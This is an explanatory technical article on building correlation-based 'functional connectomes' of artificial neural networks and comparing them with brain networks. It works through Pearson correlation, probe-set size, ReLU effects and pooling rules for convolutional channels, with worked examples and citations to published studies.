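# Correlation-based functional connectomes of artificial neural networks and the comparison with brain networks

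## What is functional connectivity, and how did it reach artificial networks?

In neuroscience, functional connectivity is the statistical dependence between the activity of different parts of a brain. Researchers usually estimate it by recording many regions at once and correlating every pair. The resulting table of correlations, or the equivalent graph with regions as nodes, is a functional connectome. Since 2019, several machine learning groups have applied the same procedure to artificial neural networks. They feed a set of inputs through a network, record how strongly each component responds to each input, and correlate the responses.

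### Artificial neural networks

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Its basic part is the artificial neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by its own weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. One common choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation for that input.

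Neurons sit in layers. In a feedforward network, the first layer receives the input, each later layer receives the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer gives the output, such as one score per image category. The layers in between are called hidden layers. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every activation of the previous layer. Wu, He and Songdechakraiwut (2025), in *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes*, trained a small network of this kind on MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. The network takes 784 pixel values as input and has hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, followed by 10 output neurons, one per digit. The first hidden layer alone has 784 × 300 = 235,200 weights.

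Networks for larger images usually begin with convolutional layers. A convolutional filter is a small block of weights that slides across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. Its output is a two-dimensional map of activations, with high values wherever the image resembles the pattern in the weights. A layer contains many filters, and the output of each filter is a channel. For colour photographs, Wu and colleagues placed six convolutional layers before the fully connected ones. The first turns the three colour channels into 32 channels, and the last produces 128. A *unit* is either a single neuron in a fully connected layer or a whole channel in a convolutional layer. Because a channel's output is a map rather than a single number, researchers have to reduce it to one value, such as its mean, before computing correlations.

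Training sets the weights, which start as random numbers. An optimisation algorithm feeds in labelled examples, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch, and training normally takes many epochs. After training, the weights stay fixed for any input.

### Pearson correlation

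If a researcher feeds $N$ inputs through a network, each unit produces a list of $N$ activations, its activation profile. The Pearson correlation coefficient measures how closely two such lists follow a straight-line relationship. To compute it, one subtracts from each list its own mean, multiplies the two sets of deviations together input by input, and adds up the products. Dividing by the overall size of the deviations in each list then removes the effect of scale. For units $j$ and $k$, with $a_{ij}$ as the activation of unit $j$ on input $i$ and $\bar a_j$ as that unit's mean activation:

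$$r_{jk} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_{ij}-\bar a_j)(a_{ik}-\bar a_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_{ij}-\bar a_j)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_{ik}-\bar a_k)^2}}$$

A correlation lies between −1 and 1. Suppose one unit has activations 1, 2, 3, 4 on four images. A second unit with activations 10, 20, 30, 40 on the same images has a correlation of 1 with the first, despite being ten times as active. A third unit with activations 4, 3, 2, 1 has a correlation of −1 with the first.

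Two units can be related even when their correlation is zero. For example, the lists −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 have a correlation of exactly zero, although each value in the first list determines its partner in the second. The relationship is V-shaped, so the falling half cancels the rising half. Jin, Ramirez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Pearson's correlation coefficient enough for functional connectivity in fMRI?* that the coefficient captures only linear dependence and may miss other interactions between brain regions.

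### How functional MRI produces a connectome

Most maps of human functional connectivity come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). Oxygenated and deoxygenated blood have different magnetic properties, which a scanner can detect. Active brain tissue changes its local blood supply, so the signal measures neural activity indirectly. The blood response typically peaks about four seconds after the neural activity, and scanners acquire an image of the brain every few seconds (Friston, 2009, *Causal Modelling and Brain Connectivity in Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*). Together, the images give a time series for each point in the brain.

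Turk-Browne's *Functional Interactions as Big Data in the Human Brain* describes a typical data set as about 100,000 voxels, small cubes of tissue that each contain a great many neurons, with each voxel measured hundreds of times. Even 50,000 voxels form about 1.25 billion distinct pairs. Partly for this reason, researchers often group voxels into a few hundred regions and average the signal within each. They then correlate every region's time series with every other's. With 200 regions, this produces a 200-by-200 table containing 19,900 distinct correlations, which is the person's functional connectome during that scan.

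*Benchmarking methods for mapping functional connectivity in the brain* (Liu, Luppi and colleagues, 2025) notes that most studies use Pearson's coefficient by default, and compares 239 pairwise statistics to see how much the map's organisation depends on this choice.

The same brain gives different maps under different conditions. In an experiment from Turk-Browne's own group, which he describes in a review, volunteers looked at pictures that blended a face with a scene and attended to one or the other. The researchers removed the part of the signal that the pictures evoked and correlated what remained. When the volunteers attended to faces, V4, an intermediate area of the visual system, became more strongly correlated with a region that responds selectively to faces. Attending to scenes strengthened V4's correlation with a scene-selective region instead, even though the nerve fibres between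 these areas can hardly have changed from one picture to the next.

### Structural, functional and effective connectivity

Neuroscientists distinguish several meanings of "connectivity" because of this difference between fibres and correlations. Sporns (2007), in *Brain connectivity*, sets out the standard division into structural, functional and effective connectivity, which he credits to a 1994 paper by Friston.

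Structural connectivity is the brain's physical wiring, meaning the synapses between neurons or, at the scale of whole regions, the bundles of nerve fibres that make up white matter. It is fairly stable over seconds and minutes. In living people, researchers estimate it with diffusion MRI, which tracks fibre bundles through the movement of water. Sporns cautions, however, that only invasive tracing can demonstrate a direct connection beyond doubt. As a graph, the wiring is sparse, because most pairs of elements have no direct link, and directed, because a nerve fibre carries signals one way.

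Functional connectivity is statistical dependence between the activity of two elements, whether or not a fibre joins them. It can fluctuate within a fraction of a second. Its matrix has a value for every pair of elements and is symmetric, because the correlation of A with B equals the correlation of B with A, so it does not show the direction of influence.

Effective connectivity is the directed influence that one region exerts on another. Friston stresses that measuring it requires a model of how the influence arises, with parameters fitted to the data. Sporns also mentions systematic perturbation, in which researchers disturb one element and observe which others respond. The matrix again has a value for every pair, but it need not be symmetric, because region A may drive region B far more than B drives A.

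A example with three regions shows how structural, effective and functional connectivity differ. Suppose region A sends fibres to B and C and strongly drives both, but no fibres connect B and C. The structural and effective graphs each have two links, from A to B and from A to C. The functional graph also links B and C, because their activity rises and falls together under A's influence. If the fibres from A to C have no effect during another task, the structural graph keeps both links, but the effective graph loses the link from A to C, and the correlations that depended on it fade.

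Both complications occur in real brains. Sokolov, Zeidman and colleagues (2018) explain in *Linking structural and effective brain connectivity* that regions without a direct fibre can communicate through a chain of intermediate neurons, and that in some contexts one region does not influence another even though they are physically connected. Some of the studies they review report straightforward associations between wiring and correlation, while others find correlated regions with no detectable direct link. Turk-Browne adds that head movement is also a source of error, since it can make two voxels correlate.

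### Why build the same map for an artificial network?

Neuroscientists rely on correlations partly because nobody has a complete wiring diagram of a human brain. Researchers studying an artificial network can read every weight and activation exactly, so a correlation map is justified only if it shows something that the weights alone do not.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2022) made that case in *Functional Network*, based partly on which units the wiring can relate to each other. In a plain feedforward network, weights join only units in adjacent layers, so no weight directly links two units in the same layer, or a unit in the first hidden layer to one in the third. Correlations cover all of these pairs. For example, in the MNIST network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, a design that Zhang and colleagues also used, the 400 hidden neurons form 79,800 pairs. Only 30,000 of those pairs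 have a weight between them, and the other 49,800 lie within a single layer.

The layered wiring also makes many standard tools of network science useless, which was another of their complaints. Brain researchers often measure clustering, the extent to which a node's neighbours are linked to one another. Clustering requires triangles, sets of three nodes that are all linked. If links run only between adjacent layers, no triangle can form, so clustering is zero for every such network, regardless of its training or performance. A graph of correlations can link any two nodes, so its clustering can differ between networks.

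After training, a network has the same weights whether it processes digits, photographs of clothing or random noise, so Zhang and colleagues argued that structure alone cannot explain why one model performs differently on different datasets. The correlations between units, however, change with the inputs. Two units that both react to curved strokes may respond almost identically across a mixed set of digits but show little correlation across a set that contains only sevens.

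A feedforward network's weights and inputs fully determine its activations, so the correlation map contains no information beyond them. It summarises how the wiring behaves on a chosen set of inputs, in a form that existing methods of graph analysis can handle. Experiments are needed to determine whether the summary keeps the interesting part of that behaviour.

In *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks*, Songdechakraiwut and Wu (2025) liken a network's weights to the white-matter fibres that diffusion MRI detects, and correlations between distant neurons to the functional connectivity that fMRI measures between regions with no direct anatomical link. The activation profile, which has one entry per input, replaces the brain scan's time series, which has one entry per moment. They argue that because artificial networks are simplified versions of brain function, methods from connectome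 research should help us understand them. This is a good reason to try the methods, but a given pattern may not mean the same thing in both systems.

### From 2019 to 2026

The approach developed over a short series of papers, under several names. Corneanu et al. (2019), in *What Does It Mean to Learn in Deep Networks?*, used graphs of correlated units to study when a network generalises to new examples and to detect adversarial attacks, which are inputs altered to make a network fail. Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues (2020), in *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set*, used such graphs to estimate how much worse a network would perform on unseen data than on its training data. Zhang and colleagues (2022) turned the correlations of fully connected networks into graphs whose links are either present or absent, called these graphs functional networks, and compared their organisation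 with that of brain networks. Songdechakraiwut and Wu (2025) introduced the name "functional connectome" for the full matrix of correlation strengths and analysed it without first discarding the weaker ones. Later in 2025, Wu and colleagues recomputed the connectome after every epoch and ended training once the change from one epoch to the next had stopped shrinking. Illeperuma, Pina and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Structure Function Search*, applied the idea to pruning, the removal of units to make a network smaller. They built a map of "artificial functional connectivity" from cosine similarity, which is like Pearson correlation but does not subtract the mean.

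## How is a functional connectome computed from a network's activations?

For a fully connected network, the computation has five steps.

1. Choose a probe set, the $N$ inputs to feed through the network.
2. Feed in each input and record the activation of each of the $M$ units. The result is a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit, so each column is a unit's activation profile.
3. Compute the Pearson correlation between every pair of columns.
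4. Take the absolute value of each correlation.
5. Set the diagonal to zero, since every unit correlates perfectly with itself.

The functional connectome is the resulting $M \times M$ matrix $G$:

$$G_{jk} = \begin{cases} |r_{jk}| & \text{if } j \neq k \\ 0 & \text{if } j = k \end{cases}$$

The third step needs only one large matrix multiplication. After subtracting each column's mean and dividing the resulting column by its length (the square root of its summed squares), one multiplies the transposed matrix by the matrix. For MNIST, Songdechakraiwut and Wu used a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, which gives a 192-by-192 connectome with 18,336 distinct off-diagonal entries. For convolutional channels, a reduction function first turns each activation map into a number, and the same steps follow.

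Suppose a network has three units and the probe set contains five images. The activation profiles are A = (0, 1, 2, 3, 4), B = (1, 3, 2, 5, 4) and C = (4, 3, 2, 1, 0). A has a mean of 2, so its deviations are −2, −1, 0, 1, 2. B has a mean of 3 and deviations of −2, 0, −1, 2, 1. The products of the deviations add up to 4 + 0 + 0 + 2 + 2 = 8, and the squared deviations of each unit add up to 10. The correlation of A and B is therefore 8/√(10 × 10) = 0.8. The same arithmetic gives −1 for A and C and −0.8 for B and C. With rows and columns in the order A, B, C, the correlation matrix $R$ and the connectome $G$ are:

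$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & -1 \\ 0.8 & 1 & -0.8 \\ -1 & -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.8 & 1 \\ 0.8 & 0 & 0.8 \\ 1 & 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The strongest edge joins A and C, even though C's activation is zero on the image that activates A most. The finished connectome therefore shows units with opposing activations as if they activated together.

Pearson correlation does not depend on a unit's scale or baseline, so multiplying all of B's activations by 100 and adding 7 would leave both matrices unchanged. This suits ReLU networks, because doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights does not change the function the network computes, and the connectome stays the same too. However, a unit whose activation barely varies and hardly affects the output can have edges as strong as any other unit's.

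### Choosing the probe set

Songdechakraiwut and Wu split their data before training and reserved one part, the "functional dataset", for computing connectomes, so that they could see how a trained network processes new inputs. Wu and colleagues used the training set because they wanted a way to decide when to stop training without holding any data back. Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis*, also used training images, because they wanted to estimate performance on new data without having any. An overfitted network may respond differently to images it has trained on, so training data and held-out data may give different graphs.

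The mix of classes can affect the correlation even more. Suppose units P and Q have activations (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1) on four images of shoes, and (4, 5, 4, 5) and (4, 4, 5, 5) on four images of coats. Their correlation is zero within each class but 0.94 across all eight images, because both units respond more to coats than to shoes. A graph built from all classes therefore mostly reflects which classes the units respond to most, while a graph built from a single class reflects how the units vary together among images of that class. Songdechakraiwut and Wu built both kinds of graph.

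Ballester and colleagues also computed graphs from the test images of one class at a time. For the most and least accurate networks, the topological summaries of these graphs resembled those from the original data in most cases. However, these summaries do not record which units an edge joins, so graphs with similar summaries can connect different units.

The number of inputs limits the precision of every correlation. If the inputs are independent and the activations roughly follow a bell curve, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about

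$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N-3}}$$

When the true correlation between two units is near zero, the standard error of the estimated correlation is 0.13 with 64 inputs, 0.06 with 256 and 0.03 with 1,024. Strong correlations have smaller errors. With 64 inputs, the standard error is about 0.05 for a true correlation of 0.8.

Taking the absolute value makes part of this random error systematic. For two unrelated units, errors of +0.1 and −0.1 both become an edge of 0.1, so they no longer cancel out on average. The average edge between unrelated units is about 0.10 with 64 inputs and 0.025 with 1,024. With 64 inputs, a network of 400 hidden units (79,800 pairs) would have roughly 80 edges stronger than 0.4 even if no two units were related. Graphs from small probe sets therefore look more strongly connected than they are, and a fair comparison between networks or classes should use probe sets of equal size.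 Splitting a ten-class probe set into single classes makes the standard error about three times as large.

Using more inputs also takes more memory. Ballester and colleagues calculate that the activations of 8,000 units on 50,000 training images would fill at least 3 gigabytes. They instead used a random sample of 2,000 images, which gives correlations near zero a standard error of about 0.02. They argued that sample correlations converge to the true ones as the sample grows, and that small changes in the correlations produce only small changes in the topological summaries computed from them. In *Connectome-Guided Automatic Learning Rates for Deep Networks*, He and Songdechakraiwut (2025) used the connectome to steer training. They drew their sample to represent the different classes and tried sizes from 64 to 2,096.

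In work on language models, the inputs are often not independent. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as one sample and built a graph from each passage of 256 to 1,024 tokens. Neighbouring tokens share a context, so 1,024 of them probably carry less information about a correlation than 1,024 unrelated images would, and the formula then underestimates the error.

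### Which units enter the graph

Zhang and colleagues included every hidden unit of their fully connected networks. Songdechakraiwut and Wu did the same for images of digits and clothing, but for colour photographs they left out the convolutional layers and kept only the hidden fully connected ones. They also excluded the output layer, which used softmax, a function that converts scores into probabilities that add up to 1. When one probability rises, the sum of the others must fall, so softmax outputs have some negative correlation whatever the network has learned. Illeperuma and colleagues based their pruning method on a map of the output layer alone. Zheng and colleagues built a separate graph for each layer and found that the graphs of the middle layers were the most informative about how well a model predicted the text.

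When a graph combines several layers, the widest layer contributes the most edges. In the network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, 56% of the unit pairs lie within the first layer, 38% join the two layers, and only 6% lie within the second. Even a large change in the correlations within the second layer would therefore barely change the average over all edges.

Very large networks have too many units for some kinds of graph analysis, so Ballester and colleagues sampled 3,000 units at a time and repeated this 20 times. They favoured units that were the most active in the whole network on at least one image, and gave every other unit a small chance of being chosen. This sampling depends on the scale of the activations, although the correlations computed afterwards do not.

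The correlation is undefined for a unit with constant output, because its deviations are all zero and the formula divides zero by zero. This can easily happen with ReLU, because a unit whose weighted total is negative for every input always outputs zero. Ballester and colleagues discarded such units, arguing that a constant activation acts only as a fixed offset for the next layer. However, discarding them can leave two networks of the same design with graphs of different sizes, and the distance that Songdechakraiwut and Wu use to compare graphs requires equal numbers of units. Giving constant units edges of zero would keep the sizes equal but would add isolated nodes.

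Units that are almost always at zero cause a less visible problem, because a single image can produce the strongest possible edge between two of them. If two ReLU units are active only on the same one of 1,000 images and at zero on the other 999, their correlation is exactly 1.

### Before or after the nonlinearity

A researcher can record either the weighted sum of a unit's inputs or the activation that the nonlinear function produces from that sum. Zhang and colleagues, Songdechakraiwut and Wu, and Wu and colleagues all used the activation, which is what the next layer receives. For ReLU units, using the activation weakens negative correlations much more than positive ones.

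The size of the effect follows from a formula in *Neighborhood Sampling Does Not Learn the Same Graph Neural Network* (2025) for the expected product of two ReLU outputs. It assumes that the two totals jointly follow a bell curve with a mean of zero. Subtracting the product of the mean outputs, and dividing by the variance of one output, turns the expected product into a correlation:

$$r_{\text{after}} = \frac{\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta - 1}{\pi - 1}, \qquad \theta = \arccos(r_{\text{before}})$$

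ReLU changes a correlation of 0.8 to 0.75 and leaves zero unchanged, but it changes −0.8 to −0.43 and −1 to −0.47. When two units have exactly opposite totals, one of them outputs zero on every input, however active the other is, so their activations no longer show much of that opposition.

Songdechakraiwut and Wu, like Zhang and colleagues, used leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative totals by a small number instead of setting them to zero. This keeps units from becoming constant but restores little of the lost correlation. With the multiplier of 0.01 that Zhang and colleagues chose, the covariance formula in *Principled Weight Initialisation for Input-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) implies that perfectly opposed totals have a correlation of −0.48 after leaky ReLU. So even when these graphs use absolute values, a perfectly opposed pair gets an edge weight about half that of a perfectly matched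 pair, which gets 1.

### Keeping or dropping the sign

Songdechakraiwut and Wu note that brain research has no accepted standard for handling the sign of a correlation. They took absolute values because they were interested in the strength of a relationship rather than its direction. Zheng and colleagues kept the sign. A third option is to set all negative correlations to zero, which *Combining network topology and information theory to construct representative brain networks* describes as common practice in network neuroscience. Doing so in the three-unit example would leave only the edge between A and B.

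A good argument for using absolute values in an artificial network is that units A and C carry the same information. C always equals 4 minus A, so the next layer can convert one into the other with a negative weight and a constant. The absolute value is therefore appropriate if an edge means that one unit's activation predicts the other's, but misleading if it means that the two units respond to the same things. Zhang and colleagues interpret tightly connected groups as units that encode similar features, but in a graph without signs such a group may also contain units that respond to opposite features.

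### Alternatives to Pearson correlation

Songdechakraiwut and Wu, like Zhang and colleagues, chose Pearson correlation partly because it takes little computation for many units and is easy to interpret. It misses nonlinear relationships, such as the V-shaped one described earlier, and cannot distinguish a direct relationship between two units from one due to a third unit.

**Partial correlation** addresses the problem of the third unit. It measures how closely two units vary together after removing what all the other units can predict linearly. In brain data, Liu and colleagues found that its family of statistics was among those that best matched the physical wiring and was the best at telling individuals apart, though its test–retest reliability was relatively low. Zhang and colleagues rejected partial correlation because it is difficult to estimate for so many units. The standard calculation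 inverts the correlation matrix, which is impossible if there are more units than inputs or if one unit is an exact linear function of others. It fails for A, B and C because A and C determine each other.

**Spearman's rank correlation** replaces each activation with its rank in the unit's profile and computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. It measures whether two units rise together, even if their relationship isn't linear. Using ranks also makes it less sensitive to a few extreme activations. For example, A and a unit with activations (0, 1, 2, 3, 100) have a Pearson correlation of 0.72 and a rank correlation of 1. However, ReLU units produce many exact zeros, which all share the same rank.

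**Mutual information** measures how much knowing one unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the other's, so it also covers nonlinear relationships. Because it has no sign, strong positive and strong negative correlations both give high values, as *Systematic evaluation of fMRI data-processing pipelines for consistent functional connectomics* points out. Zhang and colleagues decided against it because estimates from limited data are inaccurate.

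Some evidence suggests that measures that also detect nonlinear relationships give similar results to correlation. *Convergent Learning* (2015) paired units from separately trained convolutional networks, first by correlation and then by mutual information. In the first layer, seven of the eight best-matched pairs stayed the same. This test concerned the strongest relationships, so it shows less about weak edges. Jin and colleagues used fMRI data from 30 people to compare Pearson correlation with a measure that also detects nonlinear dependence. The two measures correlated at 0.83 across individual connections, and no connection had a very low Pearson value and a high value on the other measure. Pearson correlation was also more reliable. But the fMRI results may not apply to artificial units, because an fMRI signal pools many neurons, whereas a ReLU unit's activation function bends sharply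 at zero.

**Cosine similarity** is the sum of the products of two units' activations, divided by the product of the two profiles' lengths. Illeperuma and colleagues acknowledge that Pearson correlation is closer to functional connectivity in neuroscience. They chose cosine similarity because it does not depend on scale, works well with non-negative activations, and is common in research comparing representations. Pearson correlation does not depend on scale either, and the reason about non-negative activations applies better to ReLU layers than to the output layer they mapped, whose scores can be negative.

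Because cosine similarity does not subtract the mean, it depends on each unit's baseline. The two measures can therefore disagree completely, even when no activation is negative:

| Pair | Pearson correlation | Cosine similarity | Cosine similarity after adding 10 to every activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.935 | 0.997 |
| A and C | −1 | 0.333 | 0.973 |
| B and C | −0.8 | 0.542 | 0.977 |

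With the higher baseline, cosine similarity makes all three units look nearly identical, although A and C still move in exactly opposite directions.

All the measures so far compare single numbers, but some parts of a network produce several numbers per input. In *Looking Inside LLMs*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared attention heads, the components of a language model that determine which other tokens to draw on. They represented each head's response to a question as a vector, averaged over the tokens of the model's answer. For every pair of heads, they then used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of two sets of numbers that correlate most strongly. They transformed these correlations to give extra weight to values near 1, then summed them to get the edge weight. They built the graphs from questions that they left out of the later performance tests.

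## How does pooling change the graph of a convolutional layer?

A fully connected unit has one activation per image, but a convolutional channel has a map of them. In the network that Wu and colleagues trained on colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, each channel in the first layer has 1,024 activations per image. Correlating two channels therefore requires a rule for handling their maps, and the choice of rule can change the correlation between the same two channels from +1 to −1.

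### The available rules

Write $z_{ij}(u)$ for the activation of channel $j$ on image $i$ at position $u$, and $P$ for the number of positions in the map. Wu and colleagues list three reduction functions that turn the map into a single number $s_{ij}$:

$$\text{spatial mean: } s_{ij} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{u} z_{ij}(u) \qquad \text{spatial maximum: } s_{ij} = \max_u z_{ij}(u) \qquad \text{mean square: } s_{ij} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{u} z_{ij}(u)^2$$

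They call the mean square a "global norm", although a norm in the usual sense would include a square root.

A researcher can also skip the reduction, either by treating every position in every image as a separate sample, which lengthens each activation profile from $N$ numbers to $N \times P$, or by making every position a separate node, so that one channel contributes $P$ nodes to the graph. Researchers face the same choice with tokens in a language model. Zheng and colleagues treated tokens as samples, whereas Huang and colleagues averaged over them.

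Many convolutional networks also contain pooling layers, which shrink a map by replacing each small block of positions with its mean or maximum. Unlike a reduction function, which is used only for measurement, these layers are part of the network and affect its output.

### One pair of channels under each rule

Suppose two channels, A and C, have maps with only two positions, and the probe set contains three images.

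| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of channel A | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Map of channel C | (6, 0) | (5, 2) | (4, 4) |
| Spatial mean of A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Spatial mean of C | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Spatial maximum of A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Spatial maximum of C | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Mean square of A | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Mean square of C | 18 | 14.5 | 16 |

From the first image to the third, C's response becomes weaker at its peak but spreads over more of the map. Its mean therefore rises while its maximum falls. A's mean and maximum both rise, so the rules disagree about how the two channels are related:

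| Rule | Correlation of A and C | Edge weight (absolute value) |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial mean | +1 | 1 |
| Spatial maximum | −1 | 1 |
| Mean square | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| Every position as a sample | +0.51 | 0.51 |

Taking absolute values hides the difference between the mean and the maximum, because both then give the strongest possible edge. The other two rules also give similar edge weights from correlations of opposite sign. Comparisons of reduction functions should therefore use the signed correlations, since two connectomes can look alike even when the relationships behind them are reversed.

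### The spatial mean

The covariance of two spatial means is the average of the covariances between every position in one map and every position in the other:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\bar z_A, \bar z_C) = \frac{1}{P^2}\sum_{u}\sum_{v}\operatorname{Cov}\big(z_A(u),\, z_C(v)\big)$$

In the example, A's first position rises (1, 2, 3) while C's first position falls (6, 5, 4), and the products of their deviations add up to −2. C's second position rises (0, 2, 4), and the products of its deviations with those of A's first position add up to +4. A's second position is always zero, so it adds nothing. The total is +2, so the spatial means of A and C rise together, even though the channels move in opposite directions at the only position where both vary.

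The mean thus does not depend on where in the image a feature occurs, and neither do the maximum and the mean square. Shuffling the positions within each map would leave all three unchanged. Pooling therefore helps link channels that detect parts of the same object in different places, such as a wheel and a windscreen. However, it also links channels that respond to unrelated parts of a scene, such as sky and grass, if those parts tend to appear in the same photographs.

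The spatial mean can be a poor choice for activations recorded before the nonlinearity. As a filter slides over an image, each of its weights multiplies every pixel once, apart from small differences at the borders. The mean output is therefore roughly

$$\bar z_j \approx b_j + \sum_c W_{jc}\,\bar x_c$$

where $b_j$ is the filter's added constant, $\bar x_c$ is the mean of input channel $c$, and $W_{jc}$ is the sum of the filter's weights for that input channel. A greyscale image has only one input channel, so the mean output of every filter in the first layer depends almost entirely on the image's average brightness. Nearly all pairs of filters would have a correlation close to +1 or −1, whatever patterns they detect. The exceptions are filters whose weights sum to zero, as those of many edge detectors do. Their mean output would barely change from one image to the next.

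ReLU prevents this by setting negative responses to zero, so they can't cancel the positive ones. The mean of an edge detector's map after ReLU then measures how much of the image contains matching edges and how strong they are. Corneanu and colleagues define a convolutional node as the mean output of its filter, but don't specify whether they take that mean before or after the nonlinearity. The two choices could give very different graphs, at least for the first layer.

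### The spatial maximum

The maximum measures how strongly the channel's feature appears at its best match. It suits small features, which the mean dilutes. Suppose unrelated image detail adds independent random variation with a standard deviation of 1 to each of 1,024 positions. Taking the spatial mean reduces this standard deviation to about 0.03, but a feature that adds 6 at a single position raises the mean by only 0.006, which is too little to notice. The same feature would raise the maximum from about 3.2 to about 6, far more than the maximum's usual variation of about 0.35.

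By contrast, a weak, widespread feature shifts the mean more than the maximum, relative to their standard deviations. If a texture adds 0.2 at every position, the mean rises by more than six times its standard deviation and the maximum by about half of its own. Real positions are not independent, so these figures overstate the benefit of averaging, but the mean is still more sensitive to textures and the maximum to small, distinct patterns.

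The maximum is also sensitive to outliers because it depends on one position. If a map of 1,024 positions has values between 0 and 2, and a damaged pixel causes a response of 50, the maximum jumps to 50 while the mean rises by about 0.05. Because Pearson correlation is sensitive to extreme values, a few such images can determine the edge between two channels.

### The mean square

The mean square combines a map's average level with its unevenness:

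$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_u z(u)^2 = \bar z^{\,2} + \text{variance of } z \text{ across positions}$$

For channel C, the squared mean rises from 9 to 12.25 to 16, while the variance across positions falls from 9 to 2.25 to 0. Their sum falls from 18 to 14.5, then rises to 16. A strong response in one place can therefore give the same value as a moderate response everywhere.

Squaring also discards the sign, so a map of (−3, −3) has the same mean square as a map of (3, 3). This matters for outputs recorded before the nonlinearity, but not after ReLU, which leaves no negative values. It matters very little after a leaky ReLU that multiplies negative values by 0.01, because their squares are multiplied by 0.0001.

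A single damaged response of 50 among 1,024 positions adds about 2.4 to the mean square, so outliers affect the mean square more than they affect the mean but less than they affect the maximum. Taking the square root, as the name "norm" suggests, changes the correlation of A and C from −0.45 to −0.56, because it compresses large values more than small ones. A paper that uses a "norm" therefore needs to give the formula.

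### Every position as a sample

Treating each position as a sample preserves some information about location, because it compares two channels at the same position in the same image. Two channels then correlate highly if they tend to respond in the same places.

However, a channel's average response can vary across the map. In the example, A and C both respond more strongly at the first position on average. Over the six samples, the products of their deviations add up to 7, with +9 from the similarity of the two average maps and −2 from how the channels vary across images at each position. Subtracting each position's average first would remove the +9 and change the correlation from +0.51 to −0.45.

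Real networks can produce the same effect. Photographers tend to place objects near the centre, and many convolutional layers pad the image with zeros so that the filters can reach its edges. Both practices make a channel's average response differ between the centre and the border, which can make unrelated channels look connected. Subtracting the average map removes these false connections, but also any real tendency of two features to occur in the same part of the frame.

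Comparing only matching positions can also miss a close relationship. Suppose two 3 × 3 filters detect the same thin vertical line, one in its left column and the other in its right column. Their maps are almost identical, except that one is shifted by two pixels. The correlation between their spatial means would be close to 1, but the position-by-position correlation could be near zero because one channel usually doesn't respond where the other does.

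The number of samples also overstates the amount of independent data. With 1,000 images and 1,024 positions, each profile has more than a million entries, but neighbouring positions receive input from overlapping parts of the image, so they are not independent, like neighbouring tokens in a text.

### Every position as a node

Giving each position its own node keeps all the information about location. In the example, A's first position correlates at −1 with C's first position and at +1 with C's second. A's second position is constant, so its correlations are undefined. The graph shows both relationships, which the spatial mean merges into one number, but taking absolute values would make them look the same again.

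The main drawback of making every position a node, instead of pooling each channel into one, is the size of the graph. The six convolutional layers that Wu and colleagues used have 448 channels in total, which form about 100,000 pairs. The channels' maps measure 32 × 32, 16 × 16 or 8 × 8, depending on the layer, and contain 114,688 positions. These form about 6.6 billion pairs, which would take up 26 gigabytes at four bytes per correlation. The balance between layers also changes, because the first two layers have the largest maps and so contain 57% of the positions but only 14% of the channels.

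Nearby positions in the same channel will often be strongly correlated even in an untrained network, because two 3 × 3 filters at adjacent positions share six of their nine pixels and neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar. Tight local clusters in the graph may therefore partly reflect this overlap rather than anything the network has learned.

### What the published studies used

The studies of correlation graphs differ widely in how they turn a convolutional layer into nodes.

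| Study | Nodes for a convolutional layer | Reduction function |
|---|---|---|
| Corneanu and colleagues | One per filter | Spatial mean |
| Ballester and colleagues | Probably one per position | None described |
| Songdechakraiwut and Wu | None; only hidden fully connected units enter the graph | Not needed |
| Wu and colleagues | One per channel | Mean, maximum or mean square; the paper does not report which one the experiments used |
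| He and Songdechakraiwut | One per channel in the definition; the experiments use only fully connected layers | Mean, maximum or norm listed; none tested |

The entry for Ballester and colleagues is an inference. They define the nodes as all the non-input nodes of the network, without explaining what counts as a node in a convolutional layer. But they also write that persistent homology, the method they use to analyse the graph, can handle only a few thousand nodes, less than 1% of those in a modern network. For 3,000 nodes to be less than 1%, a network must have more than 300,000. VGG16, a standard image network that they use as an example, has 4,224 convolutional channels and about 8,000 hidden fully connected units, so with one node per channel, 3,000 nodes would be about a quarter of the network. This suggests that they don't treat each channel as a single node.

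If each position is a node, sampling that favors the network's most active node on each image partly resembles spatial maximum pooling, because in a convolutional layer those nodes are the peaks of the most active channels. But 2,000 images can produce at most 2,000 such nodes, so at least 1,000 of the 3,000 sampled nodes must come from the rest of the network. The sampled graph therefore mixes peaks with ordinary positions.

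Sampling is an alternative to pooling for keeping the graph small. Carpay (2023), in *Sampling methods for activation correlation graphs to predict neural network generalization*, compared random sampling with and without stratification, three methods based on neuron importance, and one based on a clustering algorithm. Some of these methods led to accurate predictions of the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's accuracy on training data and on new data.

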